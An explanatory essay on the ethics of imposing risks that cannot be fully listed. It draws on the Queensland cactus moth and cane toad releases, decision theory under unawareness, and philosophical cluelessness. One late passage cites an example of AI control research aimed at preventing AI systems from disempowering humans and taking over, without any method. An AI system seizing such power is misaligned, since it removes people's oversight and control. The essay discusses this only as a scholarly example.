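# The ethics of risks that cannot be fully specified, and of imposing them on others

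## Known risks, unknown possibilities and who bears them

The ethics of risk is the part of moral philosophy that deals with actions that may cause harm. It overlaps with decision theory, the formal study of how to choose when the outcomes are uncertain. Much work in both fields assumes that somebody can list what might go wrong and how likely each thing is. Often nobody can, and often the people or animals who would suffer the harm have no part in the choice. Two releases of foreign animals into Queensland, nine years apart, show both difficulties.

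Settlers in Australia planted prickly pear, a cactus, as hedging and used it as fodder in droughts. By 1925 it covered some 24 million hectares of Queensland and New South Wales (Raghu and Walton 2007, *Understanding the Ghost of Cactoblastis Past*). Landholders burned it, slashed it and poisoned it with arsenic, but it kept spreading by about 320,000 hectares a year. Entomologists then searched 15 countries for the plant's natural enemies and brought 52 insect species to Australia for testing. One was an Argentine moth, *Cactoblastis cactorum*, whose larvae hollow out the cactus. After the moth's release in 1926, the cactus population collapsed. An estimated 80 per cent of the infested land in Queensland was clear by 1933 (National Museum of Australia, *Prickly pear eradication*). Raghu and Walton put the cost of the programme at about £240,000 and the value of the recovered land at £10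 million.

Before the release, scientists checked whether the moth would eat other plants. The National Archives of Australia's *Waging war on the prickly pear* mentions only crops, while the Invasive Species Council also mentions native species. The risk to both was lower in Australia because cacti are native only to the Americas. *Global Actions for Managing Cactus Invasions* found no recorded harm to other plants from cactus-eating insects outside the Americas.

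In the Americas the same moth is a pest. It was introduced to the Caribbean island of Nevis in 1957 to thin out native and introduced cacti for cattle holders, according to *Reproductive Biology and Rearing Improvements of Apanteles opuntiarum*. It was found in Florida in 1989 and has since reached Texas and North Carolina. Mexican growers, who had nothing to gain from better pasture on Nevis, raise a cactus crop worth over 100 million US dollars a year, and Mexico had to eradicate outbreaks on two of its islands. The National Museum says the moth is already destroying the Mexican crop, but *Advances and Challenges of Using the Sterile Insect Technique*, a 2019 review, describes the country as free of it.

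The moth's success in Australia may also have encouraged a much worse idea, the introduction of cane toads. Beetle larvae were eating the roots of Queensland's sugar cane, and in 1935 Reginald Mungomery, an entomologist with the industry's research bureau, brought toads from Hawaii, bred them near Cairns and released 2,400. According to the National Museum of Australia's *Introduction of cane toads*, the bureau had not studied how the toads might affect wildlife, or even established that they would eat the beetles. The original proposal, which the State Library of Queensland reproduces, found "no evidence" that the toad would prove harmful, but this meant little without such research. Decades later, *A famous failure*, by Shine, Ward-Fear and Brown, confirmed that sugar production had not risen significantly after the release. The toads are poisonous and now occupy more than 1.2 million square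 kilometres. *Choose your meals carefully* reports that yellow-spotted monitors, large lizards that die from eating the toads, declined by more than 90 per cent. It would have been hard to guess which species would suffer: *Divergent long-term impacts of lethally toxic cane toads*, by Pettit, Crowther and colleagues (2021), found that another large lizard, the lace monitor, was largely unaffected.

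### Levels of ignorance

Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, a philosophical book on decisions made with an incomplete view of what might happen, use a simplified version of the moth story. A conservationist cares only about getting rid of weeds and pests. She can release the moth or go on uprooting the cactus by hand, and she draws up this table:

| | The moth eats the cactus | The moth does not eat the cactus |
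|---|---|---|
| **Release the moth** | Cactus gone | Cactus thrives, resources wasted |
| **Go on uprooting** | Cactus thrives | Cactus thrives |

The table is properly constructed, but it leaves out the possibility that matters most in hindsight, which is that the moth might eat native plants and become a pest itself. The conservationist may also have missed some options, such as a different insect or a targeted chemical.

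How serious such a gap is depends on how much the decision-maker knows to begin with. Hansson (2005), in *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, compares a roulette table with an unexplored jungle. The gambler can list every result and calculate its probability. Decision theorists reserve the word *risk*, in its narrow sense, for that situation. The explorer knows that the jungle has tigers and poisonous snakes but can only guess at the chance of an attack, and this is *uncertainty*: she can list the outcomes but has no reliable probabilities for them. The jungle very likely also contains species that nobody has described, some of them dangerous. These are missing from her list altogether, and Steele and Stefánsson call her condition *limited awareness*. (In everyday speech all of this is "risk", and so it is in phrases such as "imposing a risk on someone".)

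For the gambler's situation there is a standard method. The *expected value* of an action is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Hansson's example is an operation with a 1 per cent chance of an accident that kills five people and a 2 per cent chance of a different accident that kills one:

0.01 × 5 deaths = 0.05  
0.02 × 1 death = 0.02  
0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07 expected deaths

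An expected value calculation leaves out any accident that nobody listed, however likely that accident is. It also leaves out differences that some people care about. A 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 1,000 people and a 1 in 10 chance of killing 10 both come to one expected death, but Hansson notes that there can be moral reasons for thinking one worse than the other.

The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty in 1921. Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde summarise his distinction in *Unknowns, Black Swans and Keynesian Uncertainty*: there is risk where someone can determine definite numerical probabilities, and uncertainty where nobody can. John Maynard Keynes made a similar point in 1937, when he counted the prospect of a European war and the price of copper twenty years ahead as uncertain, but not roulette. Taken strictly, Knight's definition counts very few cases as risk. According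 to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), the only clear cases involve textbook devices such as dice and coins that everyone knows to be fair. Treating a real decision as a case of risk therefore simplifies it, which is harmless for a machine part with a long record of failures, but much less so for a new kind of part whose failure rate is an expert's estimate. Hansson calls the habit of ignoring this the "tuxedo syndrome", because the analyst prepares for a casino when real decisions are more like entering a jungle.

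Not everyone accepts that Knight's distinction is a deep one. Some hold that a probability is just a person's own degree of confidence, and that one can have a degree of confidence about tigers as easily as about roulette. The explorer's confidence can be measured by the odds at which they would bet on being attacked. The statistician Leonard Savage gave this view its classic form in 1954. He showed that anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions can be described as holding probabilities and maximising expected value, where the value is the chooser's own (Savage called this expected utility). If this view is right, uncertainty becomes something like risk, with the chooser supplying the probabilities.

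But as Steele and Stefánsson point out, Savage's theory still takes the list of possible states of the world as given. Savage acknowledged this. He contrasted two proverbs, "look before you leap" and "cross that bridge when you come to it". His theory follows the first, but he thought that proverb preposterous if carried to extremes, since a person would have to consider every policy for her whole life, in every possible state of the world, before doing anything. In practice people apply the theory to a manageable part of the world, which he called a "small world". He admitted that he had no general criteria for choosing small worlds, only judgement and experience. The conservationist's table is a small world, and it left out the possibility that caused the trouble.

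Betting odds do not help with limited awareness, because asking the conservationist how confident she is that the moth will start attacking native plants makes her aware of that possibility. She can still suspect that her list of possibilities is incomplete, and some decision models represent that suspicion with an entry meaning "something not on this list".

### Unknown unknowns

The popular name for a missing entry is an *unknown unknown*. Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, made the phrase famous at a news briefing in 2002, when he separated the things "we know we don't know" from those we don't know we don't know. The distinction makes good sense, but the British Plain English Campaign gave him its annual prize for the most nonsensical remark by a public figure. Rumsfeld did not coin the phrase. Faulkner and colleagues trace it to engineers of the 1950s, citing a work from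 1992. Lighter (2011), in *unknown unknowns*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, could confirm no printed use before US Senate hearings on the defence budget in 1969. The complaint there, about fixed-price contracts, was that the "unknown unknowns" of engineering development might upset any estimate of production costs. By that year people were already shortening the phrase to "unk-unk", which suggests that it had been around for a while and makes the 1950s date plausible.

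People can fail to consider a possibility because they have no concept of it or because they overlook it. Early industrialists could not have considered a global greenhouse effect, because the science of their day had no such idea. Someone choosing a career, by contrast, might weigh salary, hours and prestige but forget about her health. Steele and Stefánsson count both as limited awareness because, on their definition, a person is aware of a possibility only if she could take it into account in the decision at hand without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. They also doubt that there is a sharp line between the two cases. When Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, for example, scientists had already described the greenhouse effect, but it played no part in the decision.

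Why the entry is missing may not matter much when making a choice, but it surely matters when assigning blame. Unlike an industrialist of 1800, the person who forgot her health could have done better by thinking harder. If she were choosing for somebody else, that person would have grounds for complaint.

Faulkner and colleagues add a case that is easily confused with these, in which someone thinks of the possibility but wrongly rules it out. Their example is the black swan, which Europeans had treated as a byword for the impossible since Roman times, until a Dutch expedition found the birds in Western Australia in the late seventeenth century. The cane toad is at least partly an example too. Walter Froggatt, a retired chief entomologist of New South Wales, warned that the toad ate everything, bred all year round and "may become as great a pest as the rabbit or cactus". Eminent colleagues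 dismissed his fears as "radical and biologically impossible", according to Nigel Turvey in Live Science's *Everyone Agreed*. The federal health authorities did ban further releases in December 1935. Cane growers and the research bureau then lobbied the Queensland premier, according to PestSmart's *How did the cane toad arrive in Australia*, and the prime minister lifted the ban in 1936.

Froggatt had publicly warned that the toad could become a pest, and the others had heard him, so that risk was not an unknown unknown. The way the toad did most of its damage comes closer to being one. According to Turvey, nobody then understood what the toad's poison would do to native animals that tried to eat it, and the first survey of its effects on Australian fauna did not appear until 1975. Froggatt was right about the danger without knowing the mechanism, which is probably the most anyone can expect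 from a warning of this kind.

### Who decides, who bears the harm, who gains

Whether a risk is acceptable depends on who bears it as well as on its size, so even a complete list of risks with exact probabilities would not be enough to judge them. Hansson observes that expected value treats risks as impersonal. If I can earn a fortune by accepting a danger, it matters whether I expose myself or you to it, but the expected value is the same in both cases.

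Who decides, who bears any harm and who stands to gain are separate questions. The sugar industry's researchers and the politicians behind them made the decision about the toads. Cane growers were supposed to gain but did not, and the lizards died. On Nevis, the moth was meant to benefit cattle holders, but the Mexican government bore part of the cost. When one person fills all three roles, most people see little to object to. The more the roles are split between different people, the more the person who decides owes the others an explanation.

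Risks are usually labelled "voluntary" or "imposed" by others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three classes, which are risks that people take voluntarily, imposed risks that they accept, and imposed risks that they do not accept. Actual cases vary more than these three classes suggest.

The risk a rock climber takes is about as voluntary as risks get. She chooses the route, enjoys the climb, and would be the one to fall. But a rescue team may have to go up after her, and they had no say in the route. Her choice also covers only the dangers she knows about. If she knows about loose rock, she has accepted that risk, but it is less clear what she has accepted when the danger is one no climber has ever thought of.

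A train passenger chooses to travel and benefits by arriving, but the railway decides how often to inspect the brakes and keeps the money it saves by inspecting them less. The passenger has agreed to something, but not really to a particular inspection schedule, and if the train is her only way to get to work, she had little choice about boarding it.

When a company runs a chemical plant, it makes the decisions and takes the profit, while people living next door bear some of the risk. How far the company imposes that risk on them depends on their circumstances. One family may have lived there before the plant was built, while another bought its house because it was cheap and earns a wage from the plant's night shift. Either family could move away, but one may be able to afford it when the other can't.

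Nobody can ask an unborn child to consent to a risk, and she cannot refuse it, bargain over it or move away from it. She may still benefit. A child born on Queensland's Darling Downs in 1940 grew up among farms that the moth had made possible, but a child born in the north of Australia now has to live with the toads. In 2010 the Australian government thought it unlikely that anyone would ever find a way to control them across the country.

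## Making room for unnamed possibilities in a decision

The conservationist with the moth could have added a column for "something not on this list" without thinking of native plants. Philosophers call this a *catch-all*, and Steele and Stefánsson work out how to reason with one.

Their main example is solar geoengineering, which means reflecting some sunlight back into space to cool the planet. One method would be to inject reflective particles into the stratosphere, much as large volcanic eruptions do. When Steele and Stefánsson published their book in 2021, nobody had tried this at close to the scale needed to counter climate change. The Solar Radiation Management Governance Initiative admitted that the side effects were mostly unknown.

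Suppose a policy-maker can name two possible results of deployment: it cools the planet without much harm, or it cools the planet but causes severe smog. She adds a column headed "??" for an unnamed outcome. Steele and Stefánsson leave their table abstract, so the numbers here are illustrative. The values are on the policy-maker's own scale, where refraining always scores 0, and *v* is the value she gives to the unnamed outcome.

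| | Cooling, little harm | Cooling, severe smog | ?? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Probability** | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| **Deploy** | +10 | −5 | *v* |
| **Refrain** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The expected value of deploying is:

0.6 × 10 = 6  
0.3 × (−5) = −1.5  
6 − 1.5 + 0.1 × *v* = 4.5 + 0.1*v*

The named outcomes contribute 4.5, so she would deploy if she ignored the last column. Refraining ranks higher only if 0.1*v* is below −4.5. That requires *v* to be below −45, which would make the unnamed outcome more than nine times as bad as severe smog.

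The policy-maker's choice also lets us infer something about how she values an outcome she cannot describe. Assuming she maximises expected value with these probabilities, she must value the unnamed outcome at less than −45 if she refrains and at more than −45 if she deploys. Steele and Stefánsson cite a 2017 proof by the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø that this kind of inference is possible in general, provided that the person's preferences meet certain consistency conditions. A person can therefore maximise expected value while refusing a gamble that looks good on every possibility she can name.

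The zeros for refraining are a simplification, because a world that goes on warming without geoengineering could also turn out in ways nobody has thought of. If the policy-maker gives that unnamed outcome a value *w*, refraining is better only when *v* is more than 45 below *w*. So to justify refraining, she has to think that the unknown is a good deal worse if she deploys than if she doesn't, and not just that deployment might go wrong in unknown ways.

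### Expansion and refinement

Steele and Stefánsson call the discovery of a new possibility *awareness growth*, and they distinguish two forms with the example of a tenant thinking of buying a flat. At first she considers only whether her landlord will raise the rent. Then she realises that the landlord might sell, in which case the flat will not be available at any rent. This is *expansion*, because the new possibility is incompatible with everything on her old list. Next she hears that interest rates may rise, which would affect her mortgage if she bought. This is *refinement*, because each old possibility, such as "the rent goes up", now divides into a version with higher interest rates and a version without.

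The same discovery can refine a person's list of possibilities or expand it, depending on how she understood the list before. Suppose a conservationist's list includes "the moth eats the cactus." If she had left open what else the moth might eat, learning that it can become a pest refines that entry. If she had tacitly assumed that the moth would be harmless, the discovery expands the list.

Both kinds of discovery are likely with geoengineering. The "??" column covers outcomes incompatible with anything the policy-maker has named. (Once she has that column, even discovering such an outcome formally counts as refinement, since it fills in part of the "??".) But severe smog might also come either alone or with some further disruption that she can't specify, and Steele and Stefánsson allow a smaller catch-all inside the "severe smog" entry for this. Suppose she values smog alone at −2, thinks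 it equally likely to come alone or with something else, and values the whole entry at −5. Then she must value "smog and something else" at −8.

This method has a limit. She may suspect that every entry, including "smog and nothing else", divides further in ways she cannot name. She then has no fully described outcome to use as a comparison, so her choices no longer show how much of her attitude comes from the part she can't describe.

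### What the catch-all stands for

Steele and Stefánsson argue that "??" should not be read as "everything that is not on the list". To understand "everything else", the policy-maker would need some grasp of the complete set of possibilities, so that she could subtract the ones she has named. She doesn't have that grasp, and Steele and Stefánsson doubt that the idea of a complete set makes sense.

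People can allow for a possibility without describing it precisely. Someone deciding whether to cycle or drive to work may allow for "some unusual road incident" without picturing a collision or a flock of swooping magpies. The catch-all in their model is *subjective* in the same way. It stands for a broad class of possibilities that the decision-maker suspects she has left out and might later be able to describe, though the class she has actually left out may be much larger.

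An onlooker who knows more could still draw up a table with a catch-all column for everything the policy-maker has missed, and treat her as giving it a probability of zero. Some philosophers of science have used catch-alls from this outside point of view to study how scientists respond to new theories. But the policy-maker cannot use a column that only the onlooker can see. And if someone has never considered that her list might be incomplete, a description of how she reasons should not include a catch-all of any kind.

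The philosopher Chloé de Canson is more favourable to a general catch-all. Steele and Stefánsson cite a manuscript of hers for the view that a rational person would always be open to the possibility that she lacks full awareness, and so would give the catch-all some probability. They agree that wise people often reason like this, but deny that a theory of rational choice should assume everybody does, since it also has to cover people who don't realise that they lack full awareness. De Canson's advice seems right for any decision as large as geoengineering, and a policy-maker can follow it by using a subjective catch-all.

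A recent result in logic gives another reason to treat the catch-all as a suspicion. In a short preprint, *Knowing that you do not know everything*, Rathke (2026) assumes that whatever a person knows is true, and that she knows whatever follows from what she knows. Anyone who knows anything then knows the trivial truth that the world is in one of its possible states. In Rathke's model, to be missing something is to fail to know this trivial truth. So a person who knew that she was missing something would both know and not know this truth, which is a contradiction.

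Strictly, the proof establishes only that she can never *know* that something is missing. Rathke concludes that she cannot know either way, because when she reflects on what she lacks she finds nothing, whether or not anything is missing. Learning something new shows her that her earlier knowledge was incomplete, but not whether it is complete now. She can still suspect that her list has gaps. A probability of 0.1 in the "??" column expresses such a suspicion, which, unlike knowledge, can turn out to be false.

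### When a new possibility appears

Suppose the policy-maker's awareness does grow. What should happen to the probabilities she already had? Karni and Vierø proposed a rule in 2013 that they called *Reverse Bayesianism*: the old possibilities should keep the same probabilities relative to one another. If someone gives two possibilities probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and then discovers a third and gives it 0.2, the other two share the remaining 0.8 in the old proportion:

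0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48  
0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32

The ratio of the first two probabilities is 3 to 2 both before and after the third possibility is added. The name makes sense if one runs the example in reverse. Under the ordinary (Bayesian) rule for learning from evidence, a person who started with all three possibilities and then ruled out the third would scale 0.48 and 0.32 back up to 0.6 and 0.4.

Several philosophers have endorsed versions of the rule, and it is often sensible. A tenant who thinks noisy neighbours are twice as likely as quiet ones has no reason to revise that ratio when she realises her landlord might sell. But Steele and Stefánsson argue that rationality does not always require following the rule, and one of their counterexamples involves a suspected affair.

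A man sees his partner go into his best friend's house on an evening when she had told him she would be working late. He becomes convinced that the two are having an affair and are not just good friends. He tells someone else, who points out that his birthday is coming up and that they may be planning a surprise party. The man knows about surprise parties, but this possibility hadn't occurred to him, and he now doubts that there is an affair. For example, he might have given the affair a probability of 0.8 and mere friendship 0.2, and now give them 0.3 and 0.7. Under reverse Bayesianism, he should still think the affair four times as likely as friendship. That seems wrong, because planning a party is something friends do, and it would explain both the visit and the lie.

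A defender of the rule could split the episode into two steps: the man becomes aware of the party and keeps his old ratio, then revises his view of the affair. Steele and Stefánsson object that nothing prompts the second step, because the man has received no further information and now simply has the party in mind. A defender could also argue that "they are having an affair" becomes a different claim once he is aware of the party. Steele and Stefánsson consider this ad hoc, and the rule would then constrain very little of what people should believe.

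The philosopher Anna Mahtani's coin example is even more convincing. Someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin, and you think that every such coin has a lion on the tails side. You assign a probability of 0.5 to heads and 0.5 to the lion. Then you learn that some ten-pence coins have Stonehenge on that side instead. Heads should stay at 0.5, since the coin is fair, but your probability for the lion should fall, so the two are no longer equally likely.

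In each of these cases, the new possibility is evidence about the old ones. When it is irrelevant to them, as with the landlord and the neighbours, the ratio can stay the same. The policy-maker can't count on this with geoengineering. Discovering an unexpected reaction in the stratosphere could add a new harm to her list and also show that smog is much more likely than she had thought.

### What one can expect of one's later self

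Steele and Stefánsson found no general rule for how probabilities should change when awareness grows, but they defend a rule called *Awareness Reflection* for people who expect it to grow. If nothing will happen to you except that you become more aware, your present probability for something should equal the average of the probabilities you might have later, weighted by how likely you think each is.

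Their example is someone deciding whether to go to the beach. She gives sunshine 0.4, cloud 0.4 and some other kind of weather that she can't think of 0.2. She expects that once she has thought of it, her probability for sunshine will be either 0.2 or 0.6, and she considers these equally likely:

0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4

This matches her present probability, so she satisfies the rule. If the average were 0.3, she would be expecting to become less confident of sunshine once she knew more, so she should lower her confidence now. Otherwise, a bookmaker could take advantage of her. Suppose she now gives sunshine 0.4 but is certain that she will later give it 0.3. She would pay 40 pence for a bet that returns £1 if it is sunny and later sell it back for 30 pence, losing 10 pence whatever the weather.

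The rule does not determine whether 0.4 was a sensible figure to begin with, or how much probability the catch-all should have. It also does not limit how far her beliefs may move. In the example, she expects to end up with either 0.6 for cloud and 0.2 for sunshine, or the reverse. She is therefore certain that she will come to think one of them three times as likely as the other, although she now thinks them equally likely. This violates Reverse Bayesianism but satisfies Awareness Reflection. The rule also does not apply if she expects the experience to change her in other ways. Steele and Stefánsson mention mind-altering drugs, and they suggest that experimenting with geoengineering might transform the global community's values.

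They defend a similar rule for preferences, which matters more for the policy-maker. If she predicts that she would prefer to refrain once she became more aware, with nothing else about her changed, she should prefer to refrain now. It would be odd to favour deployment today while expecting to regret it just because she will understand it better. So she should already include any worry about what she might discover in the "??" column.

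### How much weight to give the unknown

If the rules of rationality do not fix the size of the catch-all, it has to be set on other grounds, and Steele and Stefánsson point to novelty, complexity and past surprises. For example, when scientists first sent information between computers the size of small houses in the late 1960s, most people could not foresee that everyone would one day carry a computer in their pocket. A person who has often been surprised by decisions of a certain kind, or above a certain level of complexity, has reason to expect more surprises from the next one. Geoengineering is both novel and complex, which is a reason to leave more room for unnamed possibilities when deciding about it.

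A decision-maker can also use the record to judge whether the surprise is likely to be welcome. People go to film festivals partly in the hope of discovering a genre they didn't know existed, so for them the unnamed outcome has a positive value. For a major new technology, a policy-maker might judge it negative on the grounds that the unforeseen effects of such technologies have disrupted natural and social systems in the past. Steele and Stefánsson offer this as an example of how she might reason, but they do not count cases, and the answer probably depends on which cases are counted. In Queensland, the introductions of the cactus moth and the cane toad would support very different values for the catch-all. Some philosophers think that unforeseen good and bad effects can be expected to balance out, in which case the catch-all column would make little difference to the decision.

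An obvious complaint about all this is that the numbers are made up. The policy-maker has never observed the unnamed outcome and cannot say what it is, so it is hard to see what could make 0.1 a better figure than 0.01. And the choice of figure matters. The next table keeps the two named outcomes in the same 2 to 1 ratio and varies only the probability of the unnamed one:

| Probability of the unnamed outcome | Refraining is better if its value is below |
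|---|---|
| 0.01 | −495 |
| 0.05 | −95 |
| 0.1 | −45 |
| 0.2 | −20 |
| 0.5 | −5 |

Someone who wanted to deploy could pick a row near the top of the table, and someone who wanted to stop deployment could pick one near the bottom. The table also shows that, unless we already know what probability the policy-maker assigns to the unnamed outcome, we can infer from her refusal only that she holds one of many combinations of probability and value.

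Steele and Stefánsson admit in their book that scepticism about the project is reasonable, and they offer several replies. One is that the catch-all differs only in degree from "some unusual road incident", to which people routinely assign rough probabilities from general experience. Another is that decision theory already relies on assumptions that no observation could confirm. Savage's theory, for instance, requires people to have preferences between options they believe to be impossible, and nobody can offer them such a choice to test this. Allowing for limited awareness adds one more such assumption.

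These replies show that the column is about as defensible as the rest of decision theory, but not that anyone's figure for it is accurate. Inferring the value from a choice also doesn't help someone who has yet to choose. The policy-maker can't justify refraining by citing a number she inferred from her own decision to refrain. The threshold is more useful, because two advisers who could never agree on the value of the unknown might still agree on whether it is likely to be nine times as bad as severe smog.

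More recent work attaches the chance of a surprise to each action. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, model a person who knows that her picture of what causes what may be incomplete. She gives every action a probability of producing something that she cannot explain, and she has a single value for being surprised in this way. The value of an action is then:

(chance of surprise × value of surprise) + (chance of no surprise × value on her current picture)

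For the policy-maker, this again gives 4.5 + 0.1*v*. One drawback is that a surprise has the same value for every action, whether it comes from a small local scheme or a planetary one. Steele and Stefánsson's table allows these values to differ.

Halpern and colleagues illustrate causal mistakes with the often-told story of a British governor in India who offered a bounty for dead cobras. In their version, he expects a score of −1 with the bounty and −2 without it. He has not considered that people might breed cobras to collect the money. They do, many of the snakes escape, and the score is −5. Suppose he had allowed a 1 in 4 chance that the bounty would have an effect he hadn't thought of, and no chance that doing nothing would. If he had scored that outcome at −5, the score he actually got, he would have been indifferent between the two options, leaving later years aside.

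Halpern and colleagues contrast the governor, who found out that he was wrong, with an imaginary tribe whose members pray every morning because they believe that the sun will not rise otherwise. They never skip a day, so they never see any evidence against the belief. A policy-maker who refrains from geoengineering for fear of an unnamed outcome may be in a similar position, because nothing that happens afterwards will show her whether the fear was justified. Steele and Stefánsson suggest running experiments to discover missing possibilities, though a small trial could easily fail to reveal an effect that appears only at full scale.

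## Whether unforeseen good and bad effects cancel out

If nobody can say what an action's unforeseen effects will be, they seem as likely to be good as bad. The good and bad effects would then cancel out, and a decision-maker could consider only the effects she can foresee. The policy-maker considering geoengineering could give the "??" column the same value whether she deployed or refrained, and so ignore it.

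Philosophers have mostly discussed this argument as a defence of *consequentialism*, the view that the right action is the one with the best consequences. On that view every consequence counts, including those thousands of years away. Lenman (2000), in *Consequentialism and cluelessness*, objected that this leaves people with no idea what to do. Many actions affect which people will exist, and whatever those people do is also a consequence of those actions. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman* give his conclusion that the consequences anyone can foresee are a tiny part of the total.

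Even trivial actions have such effects. Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, imagines stopping on the way home to help an old lady across the road. This slightly delays other people's journeys, and some of them will conceive a child that day. A delay of a few seconds almost certainly means that a different sperm fertilises the egg, so a different child is born. The effects of that child's life will probably matter more than the help given to the old lady.

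A later essay, also called *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, replies that our ignorance would not refute consequentialism, because what matters doesn't depend on whether we can keep track of it. That seems right, but it doesn't help anyone decide what to do.

### Simple and complex cluelessness

*Cluelessness* means having no justified view on which of two actions has the better overall consequences. Greaves thinks the cancellation argument deals with some cases of cluelessness but not others, and that people often misstate the argument even where it works.

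The claim that the unforeseen effects will actually cancel out is wrong. Suppose each effect is a coin toss that adds 1 to the world's value or takes 1 away. After 100 tosses the total is on average about 8 away from zero, and after 10,000 tosses it is about 80 away. The total tends to move further from zero as tosses accumulate, even though the average effect per toss shrinks. Greaves concludes that nobody can be much more than 50 per cent confident that helping the old lady will in fact turn out for the best.

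These effects can cancel out in *expected* value. Helping the old lady might lead to the birth of a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but so might walking past her. For each story in which helping has this result, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping does. If the helper gives the two stories in each pair the same probability, she can decide on the foreseeable effects alone. Greaves calls this *simple* cluelessness and doesn't think it is a problem.

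Lenman rejected this kind of reasoning because it relies on the principle that possibilities deserve equal probability when the evidence favours none of them. The principle gives contradictory answers when applied without restriction. If all you know about a book is that its cover has a single colour, you could give "red" a probability of 1/2, because the cover is either red or not red, or 1/10, because red is one of ten colours you have listed. Greaves accepts that the general principle is false but argues that some restricted version must be true, since doctors rely on one when they interpret medical trials. She admits that nobody knows how to state the restriction.

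*Complex* cluelessness arises when someone has reasons to expect one action to have better long-run effects than another, different reasons to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a donation to the Against Malaria Foundation, which hands out bednets and is ranked highly by charity evaluators because the nets save young children's lives. Saving children also affects the size of the population, since they may have children of their own and parents may have fewer children when more survive. There are serious arguments that the world has too many people and serious arguments that it has too few. Unlike the stories about the dictator, these arguments are not mirror images of each other, so the donor has no reason to give them equal weight.

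*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, a discussion note on Greaves's paper, argues that her distinction fails and that the problem is worse than she believes.

### The argument from unawareness

The bednet donor can describe the arguments about population. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, also considers consequences she has never thought of. His argument is about *impartial altruists*, who want to do whatever is best for everyone affected, however far away in space or time. The argument, which he restated in 2026, runs roughly as follows.

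An impartial altruist has reason to prefer one action to another only if she has grounds to expect that an idealised version of herself, who could add up all the consequences, would find it better. But she is unaware of many consequences and has only a coarse idea of others. For example, the outcome "the population grows" covers both very good and very bad futures.

The altruist also can't assume that the consequences she has missed balance out just because she doesn't know whether they are mostly good or mostly bad. DiGiovanni points out that the possibilities people think of are a biased sample. Someone keen to act will tend to think of ways acting could help, and someone anxious will tend to think of ways it could do harm. People also pick up ideas from their friends and from whatever they happen to read. Discovering a new danger should probably change the altruist's view of what else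 she has missed, but it is very unclear by how much.

Suppose not donating to the bednet charity scores 0, the direct benefit of donating is 5, and the long-run effects will either add or subtract 125.

| Probability that the long-run effects are good | Expected value of donating |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5 + 50 − 75 = −20 |
| 0.5 | 5 + 62.5 − 62.5 = +5 |
| 0.6 | 5 + 75 − 50 = +30 |

According to the cancellation argument, the middle row is the right one, and only the direct benefit remains. But donating is better only if the probability is above 0.48, and the donor has no evidence precise enough to rule out 0.47. DiGiovanni would have her use an *imprecise probability*, a range instead of a single number. If she can't narrow it beyond 0.4 to 0.6, the expected value of donating ranges from −20 to +30. On his view, one action is better than another only if its expected value is higher throughout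 the range. Neither option meets that condition here, so impartial concern for all the consequences gives her no reason to choose either one over the other.

DiGiovanni's own example is research on AI control, which aims to stop AI systems from disempowering humans. He supposes that working on it could change the chance of AIs taking over and colonising space by anything from −2 to +1 percentage points. The research might work, but it might also make AI companies complacent. He says the figures are "pulled out of thin air" to make the point that nobody has good grounds for more precise ones.

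A critic can accept imprecise probabilities but deny that the ranges are this wide. Greaves and William MacAskill, whom DiGiovanni quotes, think no reasonable estimate of the value of reducing AI risk goes as low as 0.001 lives saved per 100 dollars. If they are right, the whole range lies above zero. DiGiovanni replies that they underestimate how badly such work could backfire. His argument depends on judgments about particular cases at least as much as on the theory of probability.

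### Why this is not a tie

The donor's two options are not equally good. If they were, the difference between them would be exactly 0, and adding 1 to either side would settle the choice, which it does not. Greaves contrasts this case with Buridan's ass, the donkey in the story that starved because it couldn't choose between two equally good piles of hay. One extra handful in either pile would have given it a reason to choose.

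Suppose the charity finds a cheaper supplier of nets, and the direct benefit of donating rises from 5 to 6. The range, which was −20 to +30, becomes −19 to +31. It still includes zero, so the donor still can't tell whether donating is better. Donating would be better throughout the range only if the direct benefit rose above 25. Philosophers call options like these *incomparable*.

People are usually happy to toss a coin when they know that two options are equally good. Greaves observes that complex cluelessness makes them much more uncomfortable, understandably, since one option may be far better than the other.

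### Replies

Some philosophers hold that a rational person always has a single, sharp probability, however poor her evidence. The donor would then pick a number and act on it, and Greaves allows that this may turn out to be the right answer. But one donor could pick 0.5 and give while another with the same evidence picked 0.45 and didn't, and neither could show that the other was wrong. DiGiovanni admits that the ends of his ranges are arbitrary too, but he sees no sense in replacing them with a guess that is even more arbitrary. Defenders of sharp probabilities also argue that everyone has to choose something in the end. DiGiovanni answers that having to choose isn't a reason to choose one thing over another.

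Another objection is that DiGiovanni sets too high a standard for what counts as a reason. A weak chess player has a good reason to defend her king even if she has no idea what a grandmaster would play. DiGiovanni accepts that a rule of thumb can justify a preference if there is reason to think that following it tends to lead to better consequences. Chess players have such evidence because they have seen many games through to the end and know what tends to win. Nobody has ever observed all the consequences of a charitable donation, so the chess example supports the objection less than it seems to.

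In August 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion website, held an essay competition for critiques of the argument. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that it drew 76 entries, but that the judges' minds had "not been significantly changed" and they withheld the largest prize, worth up to $50,000. However, two of the three judges were hardly neutral: DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton, whom DiGiovanni credits with some of his key points.

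Elliott Thornley won first prize for an argument that even someone who uses ranges can sometimes justify preferring one action to another. Suppose a donor has two equally defensible estimates, X and Y. Charity A scores 10 on X and 0 on Y, charity B scores 0 on X and 10 on Y, and charity C scores 4 on both. No charity beats another on both estimates. But tossing a coin between A and B has an expected score of 5 on both, so it beats giving to C. Clifton liked the argument but gave it little practical weight, because an action that is best on one estimate may look terrible on another. He also doubted that people could reliably identify options like C in real life.

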